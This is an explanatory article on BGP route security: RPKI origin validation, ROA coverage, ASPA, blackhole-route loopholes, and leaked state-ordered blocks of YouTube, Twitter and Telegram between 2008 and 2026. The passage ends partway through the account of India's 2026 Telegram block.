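The maximum length sets how small a block the AS may announce within the prefix. A ROA for a /22 with a maximum length of 24 permits the /22, the two /23s inside it and the four /24s. If the holder omits the maximum length, the ROA permits only the /22.

### Valid, invalid or not found

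Suppose a router receives a route for a prefix of length *l* with origin *a*. Each entry in the router's list contains a prefix of length *m*, a maximum length *M* and an authorised origin *b*.

- The entry **covers** the route if the first *m* bits of both prefixes agree and *m* ≤ *l*.
- The entry **matches** the route if it covers it, *a* = *b* and *l* ≤ *M*.

The route is valid if at least one entry matches it, invalid if at least one entry covers it but none matches, and "not found" (also called "unknown") if no entry covers it. Networks that use ROV normally drop invalid routes and accept the other two kinds. If they also dropped "not found" routes, they would lose contact with every network that has not signed.

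YouTube could not have had a ROA in February 2008 because the system was not yet in service. The table shows how the test would have treated that day's routes if YouTube (AS36561) had signed one for its /22 with a maximum length of 22 or 24.

| Route | Origin in the path | Maximum length 22 | Maximum length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | YouTube | valid | valid |
| 208.65.153.0/24, the leaked block | Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) | invalid | invalid |
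| 208.65.153.0/24, YouTube's first repair | YouTube | invalid | valid |
| 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | YouTube | invalid | invalid |
| 208.65.153.0/24, if someone had forged the origin | YouTube | invalid | valid |

Either ROA would have made the leaked block invalid, because Pakistan Telecom was not the authorized origin. If PCCW had dropped invalid routes, the leak would have ended there.

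The stricter ROA would also have made YouTube's own repair invalid. Most of the networks that needed the repair didn't validate routes, so they would still have accepted an invalid /24 from YouTube, as they had accepted Pakistan Telecom's. But a validating network in between would have dropped the repair before it reached them. YouTube could have signed a new ROA for the /24, but the change would have taken time to spread. Li and colleagues cite a measurement in which more than 97 per cent of such changes spread in less than 100 minutes, and the whole hijack lasted 132 minutes.

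Signing for smaller blocks in advance is risky, as the last row of the table shows. A maximum length of 24 would have authorised /24s that YouTube was not announcing, so an attacker who put YouTube's number at the end of the path would have had a valid route more specific than YouTube's /22. *The Use of maxLength in the RPKI* (Goldberg, Sriram and colleagues, 2021) advises operators to avoid the field except in a few special cases and to sign only for the blocks they announce.

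### Networks further away

A false route that gets past the first provider meets two more obstacles. The older one is that networks customarily reject routes for very small address blocks. *Hyper-Specific Prefixes* (2022), a study using 67 route collectors, puts the usual limits at a /24 in IPv4, the older addressing system, and a /48 in IPv6, its successor. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, publishes counts from a router in Japan, and they show that the IPv4 limit holds firmly. Its report of 17 October 2026, posted to a mailing list of RIPE, the European operators' forum, lists 689,958 routes for /24s, 702 for /25s and none for smaller blocks.

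This limit stops most leaked blocks that cover a single address, but not one that covers a whole /24, as in 2008.

The other obstacle is ROV, which any network can apply to routes from any neighbour. It can also protect networks that don't use it: a small network that validates nothing is safe if all its providers drop the false route. But a network that does validate can still lose access to the site if its provider doesn't, as happened in the Riverbank example to a network that rejected the leaked /25.

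The largest carriers therefore matter most. *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, an article by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, says that all backbone providers and major internet providers now validate routes, and concludes that adoption by smaller providers matters less. The reasoning is sound, but tests of the carriers have found exceptions.

An attack in January 2024 showed that many networks drop invalid routes. According to Kentik (2025), a hacker used a stolen password, "ripeadmin", to log in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC and changed its ROAs so that many of the company's own routes became invalid. Enough networks around the world dropped these routes that Orange España's customers lost service. The attack also showed that whoever controls a network's ROAs can cut it off, which raises questions about the registries.

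### How many prefixes have a ROA?

In mid-2026 people quoted two figures for ROA coverage, about 60 per cent and about 67 per cent, which come from real counts of different things.

Several sources give the lower figure. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) puts it at more than 60 per cent of IPv4 prefixes, citing a monitor run by NIST, the US standards institute. According to NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*, the monitor uses every prefix-origin pair that one collector in Oregon recorded during the day. Another report on the RIPE list gives a similar result from APNIC's router on 14 February 2026.

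The higher figure comes from the US carrier Hurricane Electric. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells data on IP addresses, cites it as 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 routes on 29 June. This count combines IPv4 and IPv6 routes, and ROAs are more common for IPv6.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it includes | Share with a ROA |
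|---|---|---|---|
| APNIC's router in Japan | 14 February | IPv4 prefixes | 59.4% |
| Hurricane Electric | 29 June | IPv4 and IPv6 prefixes | 67.4% |
| Hurricane Electric | 26 July | IPv4 prefixes | 65.6% |
| APNIC's router in Japan | 17 October | IPv4 prefixes | 55.0% |

Pooling explains less than two percentage points of the gap. Hurricane Electric also counts a larger table. Its July percentages imply roughly 1.29 million IPv4 prefixes, about 200,000 more than the router in Japan had in October. Even if all the extra prefixes had ROAs, the two counts would still differ slightly, so there is probably some other difference in method or data.

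The fall in APNIC's figure between February and October is odd, because the number of prefixes with a valid ROA dropped by about 19,000 while the table grew by 50,000. The cause is unclear and the figure reflects only one router's view, so it does not establish that networks are signing less. The number of signed prefixes in Hurricane Electric's table was still rising in July. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), a post by the internet engineer Job Snijders, also recorded steady growth, with ROAs covering 1.82 billion IPv4 addresses at the end of 2025, 10 per cent more than a year earlier.

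Coverage is higher when measured by traffic. A count of prefixes gives a small company's /24 as much weight as an address range full of popular sites. NANOG's 2024 article *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* reported that ROAs covered just over half of IPv4 routes, but that 70.3 per cent of the traffic in Kentik's data went to valid routes. This is encouraging because governments usually block popular services. But no network's ROV can protect a blocked service that has no ROA.

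### How many networks check?

Counting the networks that enforce ROV is harder because their filters are private. Researchers have to send test traffic towards invalid prefixes and see whether it arrives. RoVista is the main project that does this. *Tracing RPKI Invalid Propagation using IYP & Scamper* (Gouda and Fontugne, 2025) cites a RoVista figure of 22.3 per cent of ASes fully protected from invalid routes in February 2025, and Li and colleagues cite 23.3 per cent.

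Ipregistry gives a much lower figure, 12.3 per cent, and says 36.2 per cent of ASes don't validate at all. It took both figures from a July 2026 RIPE Labs article by Antonio Prado, which cited earlier measurements. They match the results of the 2023 paper that introduced RoVista, so they are probably old figures rather than evidence of a decline.

These percentages count a national carrier and a small office network equally, so they don't measure the share of internet users that ROV protects. A network also doesn't count as "fully protected" if it lets even some invalid routes through. If large carriers reject a leaked block, most of the remaining 77 per cent of networks could be unharmed.

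### Why invalid routes persist

Most invalid routes are neither attacks nor leaks, which makes it harder for operators to enforce ROV. Li and colleagues collected routing tables every four hours from January 2023 to July 2024. Over that period, the share of prefixes with a ROA rose from 43.6 to 52.8 per cent, but the number of invalid prefixes fell only from 7,989 to 6,802. A single router receives fewer, partly because its neighbours may have dropped some already. APNIC's router in Japan had 1,416 in October 2026.

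The study found 42,654 different invalid prefixes in all and attributed 96.9 per cent to faulty ROAs. Earlier methods could explain 83.1 per cent, mainly by spotting that the two networks involved belonged to the same company, or that one was the other's provider. The new work explained most of the rest through two business arrangements that leave little trace in routing data:

- **Leased addresses.** A company that rents out a block normally keeps control of its ROAs. If it forgets to authorise the tenant's AS, the tenant's perfectly legitimate routes are invalid.
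- **Hidden transit.** A customer may ask a provider to announce its addresses under the provider's own number, often so that the provider can filter out attack traffic. If the customer's ROA does not name the provider, the route looks just like a hijack.

To identify hidden transit and direct leases, Li and colleagues looked for networks that appeared to offer these services to at least five others, and treated invalid routes connected with them as ROA errors. In their checks, the method classed none of the 208 invalid prefixes announced by known hijackers as ROA errors, and 174 organisations confirmed that 349 suspicious prefixes were misconfigured. But a leaked block from a large national carrier could have the same pattern as hidden transit, with a provider announcing a small part of someone else's address block under its own number. Some of the supposed ROA errors may therefore be leaked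 blocks.

The mistakes last because they often do little harm. Most invalid prefixes lie inside a larger block with an acceptable route, so traffic still arrives when a network drops the invalid route. Li and colleagues tested 6,152 invalid prefixes from about 5,000 measurement devices and found that 3.1 per cent were unreachable from at least one device. Owners fixed 34.2 per cent of those within a day. They fixed only 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones within a day and 40.6 per cent within two months.

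All eight large internet providers in the study's survey said they had no automatic way to compare their ROAs with live routes. All eight had deployed ROV, but five were still announcing invalid routes. These invalid routes make leaked blocks harder to notice. Cloudflare Radar and GRIP, two public systems for detecting hijacks, flagged 6,114 invalid prefixes as hijacks during the study, but Li and colleagues judged that 82 per cent of those were probably ROA errors.

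### Forged origins and path validation

ROV checks the network number at the end of a path, but BGP does not stop a network from putting another network's number there. In August 2026 an attacker did this with a route for 256 addresses belonging to a vendor of hosting software. Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026) reconstructs the path from public collectors and reports that it ended in AS24940, which belongs to the German hosting company Hetzner, though Hetzner's routers had never sent the route. According to Everywan's *The route hijack RPKI called valid* (2026), the ROA permitted prefixes as small as /24, so the false route counted as valid. Several servers requested an update and installed a malicious one.

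Accidental leaks rarely involve a forged origin. An engineer who creates a null route has no reason to forge one, so the leaked route shows the network's own number as its origin. Forgery matters more for deliberate hijacks, including any by a state that wanted its block to spread.

Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a newer part of the RPKI, addresses forged paths. An AS signs a list of its transit providers, and other networks check each path against these lists. Cloudflare compares a normal path to a mountain. The route climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between peers at the top, and then descends from provider to customer. Starting at the origin, the checking network looks at whether each AS has listed the next one as its provider. It then does the same backwards from the receiving end. If the two slopes don't meet, the route has gone down to a customer and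 up again, which is a leak.

ASPA would also expose many forged origins. If Pakistan Telecom had pretended to pass on a route from YouTube, the path would have ended "17557 36561", and YouTube's list of providers would not have included Pakistan Telecom. Cloudflare notes that a provider could still go undetected if it invented a direct link to another network and announced the false path to its own customers, because ASPA has no information about peers.

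ASPA alone would not have stopped the 2008 leak. The path was "3491 17557", and PCCW was Pakistan Telecom's provider, so every step would have passed its check. ASPA records which networks may carry each other's routes, but not which prefixes belong to whom, so it needs ROV to catch a false origin. Only-to-Customer, a simpler measure that marks routes sent down to a customer to stop them from going back up, also needs ROV, because it does not stop a network from announcing another network's prefix to its provider as its own.

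ASPA is also at an early stage. Snijders counted 556 networks with a signed list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year before. Hurricane Electric's count, as relayed by Ipregistry, had reached 2,229 by 26 July 2026, or 2.54 per cent of networks. The specification was still a draft in early 2026, and Snijders thought it might be final late in the year. Hurricane Electric already uses ASPA in its filters for all customers and peers.

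### Very small blocks that skip the check

Some carriers have created the most awkward gap on purpose. Bryton Herdes, a network engineer at Cloudflare, described it at a network operators' conference in Chicago in June 2026. *False immunity* traces the trouble to a false route for 1.1.1.1/32, the single address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Cloudflare announces the surrounding /24 and has a ROA for it. The false route came from Etisalat's network in Egypt, passed through Telecom Egypt and entered AS3356, the network of the US carrier Lumen. Colt in Europe and Cirion in Latin America also use that network number.

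The route should have failed ROV on both origin and length. *False Immunity* (Mattke, 2026), by an engineer who attended the talk, reports Lumen's explanation. Lumen ran ROV on prefixes up to a /24 but checked longer ones only against the routing registries. Some customers with several links pay to steer traffic for individual addresses onto one link, which they do by announcing /32s that their ROAs don't permit. Telecom Egypt's registry entry indirectly included Cloudflare's network among those behind it, so the /32 passed the registry check. Lumen's network could no longer reach 1.1.1.1, though 1.1.1.2 and 1.1.1.3 still worked.

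Herdes then tested 15 of the largest carriers. He signed a ROA for one AS with a maximum length of 24, announced a single address inside the block (a /32) from a different AS, and made sure the registry entries would let the route through. He sent the route to one carrier at a time and tried to reach the address from inside that carrier's network. He repeated the test in IPv6 with a single address (a /128).

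Thirteen carriers rejected the routes, including PCCW, which had let the YouTube leak through in 2008. Lumen accepted the IPv4 route but not the IPv6 one, and Zayo accepted both. Two out of 15 is a small share, but their customers include many other networks. The true number could also be higher, because Herdes could test each carrier only through Cloudflare's business relationship with it. A carrier might be more lenient with routes from a paying customer, and leaked blocks usually arrive from customers.

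These carriers exempt the same routes from both the prefix length limit and ROV, so a national provider's leaked null route for one address could make that address unreachable for all of a carrier's customers. Such a leak would be hard to detect from outside the carrier's network, because the carrier doesn't pass the /32 to its peers and few collectors would record it.

### Blackhole signals

Remote-triggered blackholing leaves a similar hole in more networks. It helps victims of floods of malicious traffic. The victim announces the address under attack to its provider as a /32 tagged with the BLACKHOLE community, and the provider discards all traffic for that address before it can fill the victim's link. The address goes offline, but the rest of the victim's network stays online.

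A strict check would reject most of these signals, so providers have tended to skip it. For example, if a victim's ROA covers a /24 and doesn't allow smaller blocks, the victim's own /32 announcement is invalid. Herdes (2026) wrote in *RTBH Support Across the Industry*, a message to the North American operators' list, that most big providers filter blackhole routes by registry data alone.

On 27 June 2024 the Brazilian network Eletronet announced 1.1.1.1/32, and at least one of the largest carriers accepted it as a blackhole route. Cloudflare (2024) reported that over 300 networks in 70 countries lost access to the address at once, though this affected less than 1 per cent of users in countries such as the UK and Germany. The ROA for the /24 didn't help on networks that didn't check it. In his 2026 talk, Herdes showed another case, in which a large carrier discarded traffic for Cloudflare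 addresses because an unrelated network had asked it to.

A leaked block with this label could do more damage than an ordinary one. The provider would discard the traffic itself instead of sending it to the blocking network, whose links might otherwise fill up and alert its engineers.

Operators disagree about whether blackhole routes need a ROA check. In a thread that Bertenbreiter (2026) started on RIPE's routing list in August, one engineer thought the check was unnecessary if the routes arrived with the right label. Snijders replied that ignoring validation because of the label was like having "welcome01" as a default password. He recommended offering blackholing only to direct customers, and letting each customer blackhole only addresses that it originates itself and that a ROA authorizes it to originate. His sample configuration adds NO_EXPORT to all of these blackhole routes and drops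 other invalid routes as usual.

Snijders would prefer a different test, though common routers can't yet perform it easily. A provider would accept a request to blackhole an address only from the neighbour to which it was already sending traffic for that address. That neighbour could already discard the traffic, so the request gives it no new power. A foreign network trying to block YouTube or Cloudflare would fail this test because the provider normally sends traffic for those services elsewhere.

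James Bensley, another engineer in the thread, argued that address holders should raise the maximum length in their ROAs to 32 and rely on ASPA to catch forged paths. Ben Cartwright-Cox objected that many providers accept very small address blocks inside their own networks, so this would allow hijacks that outsiders could not see. Cartwright-Cox's argument is stronger for now because ASPA covers under 3 per cent of networks.

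In July Herdes favoured a router setting that would ignore the maximum length for blackhole routes but still check the origin. DE-CIX, which runs internet exchange points, already does this on some of its equipment. Snijders thought it unsafe unless the neighbour sending the request must also be the origin named in the ROA. By late August Herdes was arguing instead for a separate signed object that would authorise only discarding. A draft exists, but address holders would have to sign again, and registries and router makers would have to support it. Until operators settle on a fix, Herdes advises against pressing more networks to offer blackholing, because each one that does gives hijackers another place to use it.

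## Which blocks leaked between 2009 and 2025, and how far did they spread?

Governments kept ordering blocks after 2008, and some leaked. Doug Madory, director of internet analysis at Kentik, has followed many of these cases. His *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026) calls them "intentional, but also accidental" because the operator means to hijack a service's addresses for its own users but does not mean to send the route abroad. An ordinary route leak is entirely accidental. In November 2018, for example, the Nigerian carrier MainOne misconfigured a router and passed genuine routes to China Telecom (Madory 2023, *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*).

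The well-documented leaked blocks date from 2017 to 2024. Others probably happened before 2017, since Qrator wrote in 2018 that less famous ones had kept happening throughout the decade, but it did not list them.

### Iran's blocks on adult sites and Telegram

In January 2017 the Telecommunication Company of Iran (TCI), the country's biggest provider, leaked a block on pornography. IBTimes UK's *Iran blocked 256 porn websites and has somehow stopped worldwide users* reported that the state had ordered TCI to block 256 sites, and that TCI did so with false BGP routes. Carriers in Russia, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia accepted the routes, and their users got blank pages. Users in Oman may have lost the sites too, because many providers in the region follow routes from Iran. The Next Web's *Iran hates porn so much it broke the Internet in Hong Kong* (2017) reported that the leak began on Thursday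 5 January, and IBTimes UK reported that providers abroad took more than 24 hours to realise what was happening.

The figure of 256 sites is suspicious because a /24 prefix contains exactly 256 addresses. Someone may have mistaken the number of addresses in one blocked prefix for a count of websites. One address can host many sites or none, so the true number could be quite different.

More routes leaked within days. On 11 January, in *OmanTel hijacking of IP space*, Mauch (2017) warned North American operators about a false route for 206.125.164.0/24. He posted nine copies of the route from a RouteViews collector, each from a different volunteer network. All nine had come through the Omani carrier Omantel, which had received the route from AS12880, an Iranian network. Eight listed the origin as AS65050, a number reserved for internal use, so the route was almost certainly never meant for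 outsiders.

AS12880 had also repeated its own number about ten times in the path, which normally makes routers less likely to choose a route. That had no effect here because apparently nobody else was announcing the same /24, so routers had no alternative. Mauch advised operators to at least reject any path containing a private number. This filter needs neither a ROA nor a list of customers. It would have caught eight of the nine copies, but some network had already removed the private number from the ninth.

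TCI leaked routes again on 30 July 2018, this time for three Telegram prefixes. Iran had already banned Telegram, though tens of millions of Iranians still used it. Global Voices' *Iran's telecommunications company illegally rerouted Telegram app traffic* (2018) reported that the false routes lasted about an hour. Qrator found that two of the largest carriers, Tata and KPN, had accepted them from customers and passed them on. Those customers' registry entries did not include Telegram's networks, so filters built from the entries would have stopped the routes.

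People disagreed about whether this was an accident. Iran's telecommunications minister, Mohammad Javad Azari Jahromi, said early reports indicated that TCI had been reorganising its network in two cities that morning, and he threatened the company with a heavy fine whether or not it had acted on purpose. Hamid Kashfi, a security expert, told the Center for Human Rights in Iran that an accident was "very, very unlikely", because blocking Telegram was a strategic matter for the state. CyberScoop's *Telegram traffic from around the world took a detour through Iran* noted that organisers were using Telegram to call protests for the next day. Cisco Talos, a security research group, suggested another motive by grouping BGP hijacking with fake login pages and cloned apps as ways to collect Iranian users' private information.

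A Global Voices report that Telegram stopped working even for people using virtual private networks (VPNs) supports Kashfi. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a machine abroad, which gets around a block that stays inside Iran but doesn't help if that machine's network has also accepted the false route. Iran's censors therefore had a possible reason to want the route to spread, which Pakistan's censors did not have in 2008.

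The other details fit an accident better. Qrator counted nine affected networks, including Iranian, Russian and British ones, and thought the routes looked like regular static routes. If those nine networks held the announced addresses, which seems to be what Qrator counted, TCI leaked a batch of mostly unrelated internal routes. A mistake during maintenance would explain that more easily than a plan to cut off Telegram abroad. Qrator called its account a hypothesis. Spying seems the least likely explanation for this hour, because a spy would want Telegram to keep working.

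Ukraine also leaked a block, according to Madory's *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes* (2023). It seems to have followed the sanctions of May 2017, when President Petro Poroshenko ordered a three-year block on Russian services including the social network VKontakte and the search engine Yandex (DW, *Ukraine imposes sanctions on Russian web services*, 2017). Madory doesn't name the network or the prefixes.

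### Myanmar, Russia, Iraq and Brazil

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Four days later, the transport and communications ministry ordered providers to block Twitter and Instagram. One provider, Campana Mythic (AS136168), announced 104.244.42.0/24, the Twitter prefix containing twitter.com's addresses. The Internet Society's *Did someone try to hijack Twitter?* (2021) reports that the announcement leaked from 15:51 to 18:58 UTC.

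The best account of the leak's effects is *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*, by Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues (2021). They found the route in networks in Singapore and Vietnam, and Kentik's traffic data showed a small volume of foreign Twitter traffic going to Campana. They also had private confirmation that the leak was accidental.

On 28 March 2022, during Russia's crackdown on social media after its invasion of Ukraine, the Russian provider RTComm (AS8342) announced the same /24. The leak lasted about 45 minutes. In *BGP hijack of Twitter by Russian ISP*, Madory (2022) thought that RTComm, like Campana, had probably wanted to discard its own users' Twitter traffic.

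*Twitter Outage Analysis* (Villemez, 2022) reports that test locations run by the monitoring company ThousandEyes in Toronto, Leipzig and Columbus, Ohio, lost all their traffic to Twitter, while most users outside Europe had no trouble. Columbus recovered early because its provider stopped using the false route before RTComm withdrew it. Twitter could not have copied YouTube's 2008 attempt to win back traffic with a more-specific route, because it was already announcing a /24 and most networks reject anything smaller.

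Iraq blocked Telegram in August 2023 after a leak of confidential information, saying it wanted to protect its citizens' personal data. All internet service in Iraq outside the Kurdistan region passes through a government network, AS208293, which normally originates no routes. At 13:52 UTC on 5 August, it began originating ten prefixes. Nine belonged to Telegram, and the tenth had last belonged to Subspace, a defunct network company. Madory could not explain why the tenth was there.

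The ten routes spread very unevenly. The route for 149.154.160.0/20 went around the world, but the route for 149.154.160.0/22, a quarter of the same block, hardly spread. The wide spread of the /20 did little or no harm because Telegram was announcing smaller blocks inside it, so Telegram's traffic still went to the right place. Madory found no reports of disruption outside Iraq.

In 2024 Brazil ordered internet providers to block X (formerly Twitter), and one of them, AS263276, leaked its false routes. Madory reports that other networks filtered out these routes almost completely.

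| Leak | Order behind it | Network and prefix | Duration | Effect abroad | Observers that saw the route | ROA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, January 2017 | Block on a reported 256 sites, many of them pornographic | TCI; AS12880 for 206.125.164.0/24 on 11 January | More than 24 hours, then further leaks | Sites lost in Russia, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia and possibly Oman | At least 9 RouteViews volunteers for the 11 January route | Unknown |
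| Iran, July 2018 | Existing ban on Telegram | TCI (AS58224), three Telegram prefixes | About 1 hour | Spread through Tata and KPN; countries unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | Ministry order to block Twitter and Instagram | Campana Mythic (AS136168), 104.244.42.0/24 | 3 hours 7 minutes | Some traffic lost in South-East Asia | 5 RIPE volunteers | No |
| Russia, March 2022 | Crackdown on social media | RTComm (AS8342), 104.244.42.0/24 | About 45 minutes | Some users cut off in Canada, Germany and the US | At least 20 RIPE volunteers | Yes |
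| Iraq, August 2023 | Ban on Telegram over personal data | AS208293, ten prefixes | Unknown | No reported disruption | Worldwide for one /20, very few for a /22 inside it | Yes for the /22, no for the /20 |
| Brazil, 2024 | Block on X | AS263276, prefixes unknown | Unknown | No reported disruption | Very few | Probably |

The figures allow only a rough ranking of the leaks because they count the observers that saw each one, not the share of all observers that did. The number of volunteers changes over the years, and Madory used Kentik's own set of sources.

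### One Twitter prefix, without a ROA and then with one

The two leaks of 104.244.42.0/24 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because in both cases a provider under political pressure announced the same 256 addresses under its own AS number. Twitter had no ROAs when Campana announced the prefix. It created one for this /24 on 25 November 2021, four months before RTComm's leak.

The Internet Society's *Lesson Learned* (2022) credited Twitter's ROAs with keeping the Russian leak from becoming a global outage. This is plausible, but the spread of the Russian and Burmese routes is weak evidence for it. Madory later wrote that the Russian route had spread only "slightly less" than the Burmese one, and warned that the two were hard to compare. The Internet Society's own data suggest that the Russian route spread further. It reported that five of RIPE's volunteers had seen the Burmese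 route in 2021, but the messages it reprinted for the Russian route in 2022 came from 20 different volunteers.

There was no ROA during the first leak, so one cannot explain why the leak stayed small. In *burma hijacks twitter*, Bush (2021) told other operators on the day of the leak that only South-East Asia seemed affected. He reasoned that the major intercontinental carriers must have refused the route, and that origin validation could not be the reason.

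The Internet Society said other networks had dropped the route because a public routing registry listed Twitter as the origin. Some probably did, but many could have ignored the false route without any filter. In 2008, YouTube had been announcing only a /22, so Pakistan Telecom's more specific /24 won everywhere it went. Twitter, however, was announcing the same /24 as Campana, so each network chose between two equally specific routes by its usual preferences. The collectors' data look the same whether a volunteer network rejected Campana's route or just preferred Twitter's.

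Villemez also noted that Twitter linked directly to many large carriers, which gave them very short paths to the real site. This would have helped in both years.

Two of the networks that accepted Campana's route, AS18106 and AS23673, sent Twitter's traffic to Myanmar even though they had direct links to Twitter. When Campana withdrew the route, both switched to direct paths in which Twitter had listed its own number twice. Campana's path had only one entry, and the two networks may have chosen it because it was shorter.

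The leaking networks also had very different connections. According to Madory, Campana leaked its route at an internet exchange, where networks mostly meet as peers, so the leak had little chance to spread. RTComm's route went through MTS, a large Russian carrier with many foreign connections. Networks well outside Russia appear in the first 40 seconds of messages.

The Internet Society concluded that RTComm's other neighbours, including Rostelecom and Hurricane Electric, had filtered the route. But its data show that at least one of them, the Swiss provider IP-Max, was using the false route, which it had received from MTS. If IP-Max had enforced route origin validation, it would have dropped the route whichever neighbour sent it. RTComm may not have announced the route to IP-Max, or to other neighbours that seemed to have filtered it.

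MTS was also blocking Twitter, but more safely. Its Moscow routers had a separate /32 route for each of Twitter's addresses, with a private AS number as the origin, and routes that small don't spread far.

The Russian leak therefore started from a better-connected network but did not become a global outage, so the ROA probably helped. The two events differ in too many ways to tell how much.

Evidence from individual networks is more convincing. On the morning of the Russian leak, Weaver (2022), in *Routes to twitter via 8359 8359 8342*, asked other operators whether they saw Twitter's route going through MTS. Peter Potvin replied that his routers in Toronto and New York had received that route and were discarding it as invalid. The ROA protected Potvin's network, while the ThousandEyes test location in Toronto lost Twitter completely.

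A Twitter network engineer also told Madory that the company had seen significantly less disruption in 2022 than in 2021, and that colleagues attributed this to RPKI. Madory presents this as an anecdote, and no figures are public, but it deserves some weight because only Twitter could see all of its own traffic.

### Other comparisons

A few days after its Twitter leak, Campana announced 1.32.58.0/24, a prefix whose ROA named a different origin. The Internet Society counted three volunteers that saw this route, compared with five for Twitter's, and took the difference as a sign that ROAs work, but the numbers are too small to support that. The legitimate holder of the addresses also accepted the route, so this may have been a business arrangement with an out-of-date ROA rather than a hijack.

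The Iraqi leak is a better test in one respect, because the same network announced prefixes with and without ROAs at the same moment. That avoids the differences in connections and timing that complicate the Twitter comparison. The /20 had no ROA and spread worldwide, while the /22 had one and barely spread.

But the two prefixes also differed in that Telegram was announcing the /22 itself and not the /20, so only the false /22 had a competing route. The Myanmar leak shows that a competing route can be enough to keep a leak small. Madory gave both reasons in 2023. In 2026 he wrote that route validation had probably limited the Iraqi leak, but that it was impossible to know for sure.

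In a clean test, one network would leak two prefixes of the same size that their owner was also announcing, and only one of the prefixes would have a ROA. None of these accidents met those conditions.

### Why nobody knows how often blocks leak

Leaked blocks are probably more common than six or seven cases in eight years would indicate. People notice a leak when a service stops working abroad, so leaks that filters stop attract little attention. Madory suggests this is why few people have heard of the Brazilian case.

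This makes any trend hard to interpret. If fewer leaks are reported in future, operators may be making fewer mistakes, or other networks may be discarding more of the bad routes. The known leaks also probably spread further than the typical leak, because people report the ones that were badly filtered.

Leaks that affect famous targets are also more likely to be noticed. Every victim in the table from 2018 onwards is Telegram or Twitter, which have huge numbers of users and engineers who watch their routes. A block on a small foreign news site could leak for days before anyone connected the complaints with a government order. The route for 206.125.164.0/24 is on record because Mauch happened to post it.

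Archives that record a false route usually don't show its purpose. Analysts identify a leaked block by matching the route with a known blocking order, but this can leave room for doubt, as in the arguments over Iran in 2018. In 2017 the Russian state carrier Rostelecom leaked what Madory calls a "curious" set of routes, including those of major financial institutions. He groups the incident with cases where local traffic manipulation leaked out, but he doesn't say what Rostelecom was trying to do.

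The list also depends heavily on Madory, who reported the Iraqi and Brazilian leaks, drew early attention to the Russian one and co-wrote the Myanmar study. Leaks that he and a few other specialists missed may never have been reported.

Researchers could improve on this by searching the routing archives for networks that falsely announced themselves as the origin of blocked services' prefixes on the dates of known blocking orders. They would find some leaks that caused no outage, but would miss any that stopped at the first provider, because none of the networks that volunteer data to the archives would have carried the route.

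## Why did India's 2026 block of Telegram reach users abroad?

On 16 June 2026 the Indian carrier Reliance Communications (Rcom) leaked the false routes it was using to block Telegram. Telegram had ROAs for all its routes, and most large carriers were dropping invalid routes by then. Some people outside India still lost access because Rcom's transit provider accepted the false routes and passed them on.

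### An order against exam fraud

The block was meant to protect NEET (UG), India's entrance exam for medical schools. The National Testing Agency held the exam on 3 May and cancelled it on 12 May because a question paper had allegedly leaked through Telegram groups, according to South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking to block user* (2026). The agency scheduled a new exam for 21 June. Telegram channels with names such as "Private Mafia" were asking students and their families to pay for the papers.

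Officials raised the problem with Telegram on 3 June, as The Pioneer's *Google restores Telegram after temporary ban linked to NEET paper leak concerns* (2026) reported. On 16 June the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ordered a nationwide block until 22 June under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block online information for reasons such as public order. The ministry also told Telegram to disable message editing for users in India until 30 June. Officials argued that fraudsters had used the feature to fake evidence of leaks after the event.

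Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, objected that the ban punished more than 150 million Indian users instead of the insiders who had leaked the exam, and Free Press Journal reported his complaint that the leaked material had moved to other apps. Telegram challenged the order in the Delhi High Court and lost on 19 June. According to The Pioneer's *Delhi HC backs Telegram block* (2026), the court had to decide whether the government had properly considered its decision and whether blocking a whole platform was proportionate. Neither question concerned the routing leak. The government let the block expire at midnight on 22 June.

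Indian providers had mostly used DNS for earlier blocks. This time the government asked them to drop traffic to Telegram's IP addresses as well, according to *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config* by the network researcher Anurag Bhatia (2026). Telegram is easy to block this way because it has its own AS numbers and address blocks.

Indian providers blocked Telegram in several ways. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) analysed tests that volunteers ran on their own devices for OONI, a project that measures censorship. Three providers, including Reliance Jio, the country's largest telecom operator, gave false DNS answers for telegram.org. On other networks, connections to Telegram's addresses failed. Tatanet and Vodafone Idea let the connection start but interrupted it as the encrypted session opened. Rcom used BGP to block Telegram.

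### The sequence on 16 June

The times in this table come from Madory's analysis for Kentik and from Bhatia's posts, except the first, which is the time stamp on Deccan Chronicle's *Telegram App Blocked in India Till June 22 Ahead of NEET-UG Re-Exam* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40 | Indian press reports the block |
| 07:17 | Rcom (AS18101) begins originating several Telegram prefixes |
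| Between 07:17 and 16:14 | Telegram announces smaller blocks inside them and regains its traffic |
| 16:14 | Rcom begins originating the smaller blocks too, and traffic goes to India again |
| 18:28 | Durov publicly accuses "Reliance" of sabotage |
| 20:17 | Some of the false routes have disappeared outside India, others are still visible |

Madory found that Rcom received and dropped a small portion of the world's Telegram traffic from the moment the hijack began. The traffic returned after Telegram announced more-specific routes, but Rcom's second set of announcements diverted it again until those routes were withdrawn.

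The false routes therefore circulated for about 13 hours, compared with just over two for YouTube in 2008. The disruption was shorter than the routes' 13 hours because Telegram recovered for part of the day.

### The contest of more-specific routes

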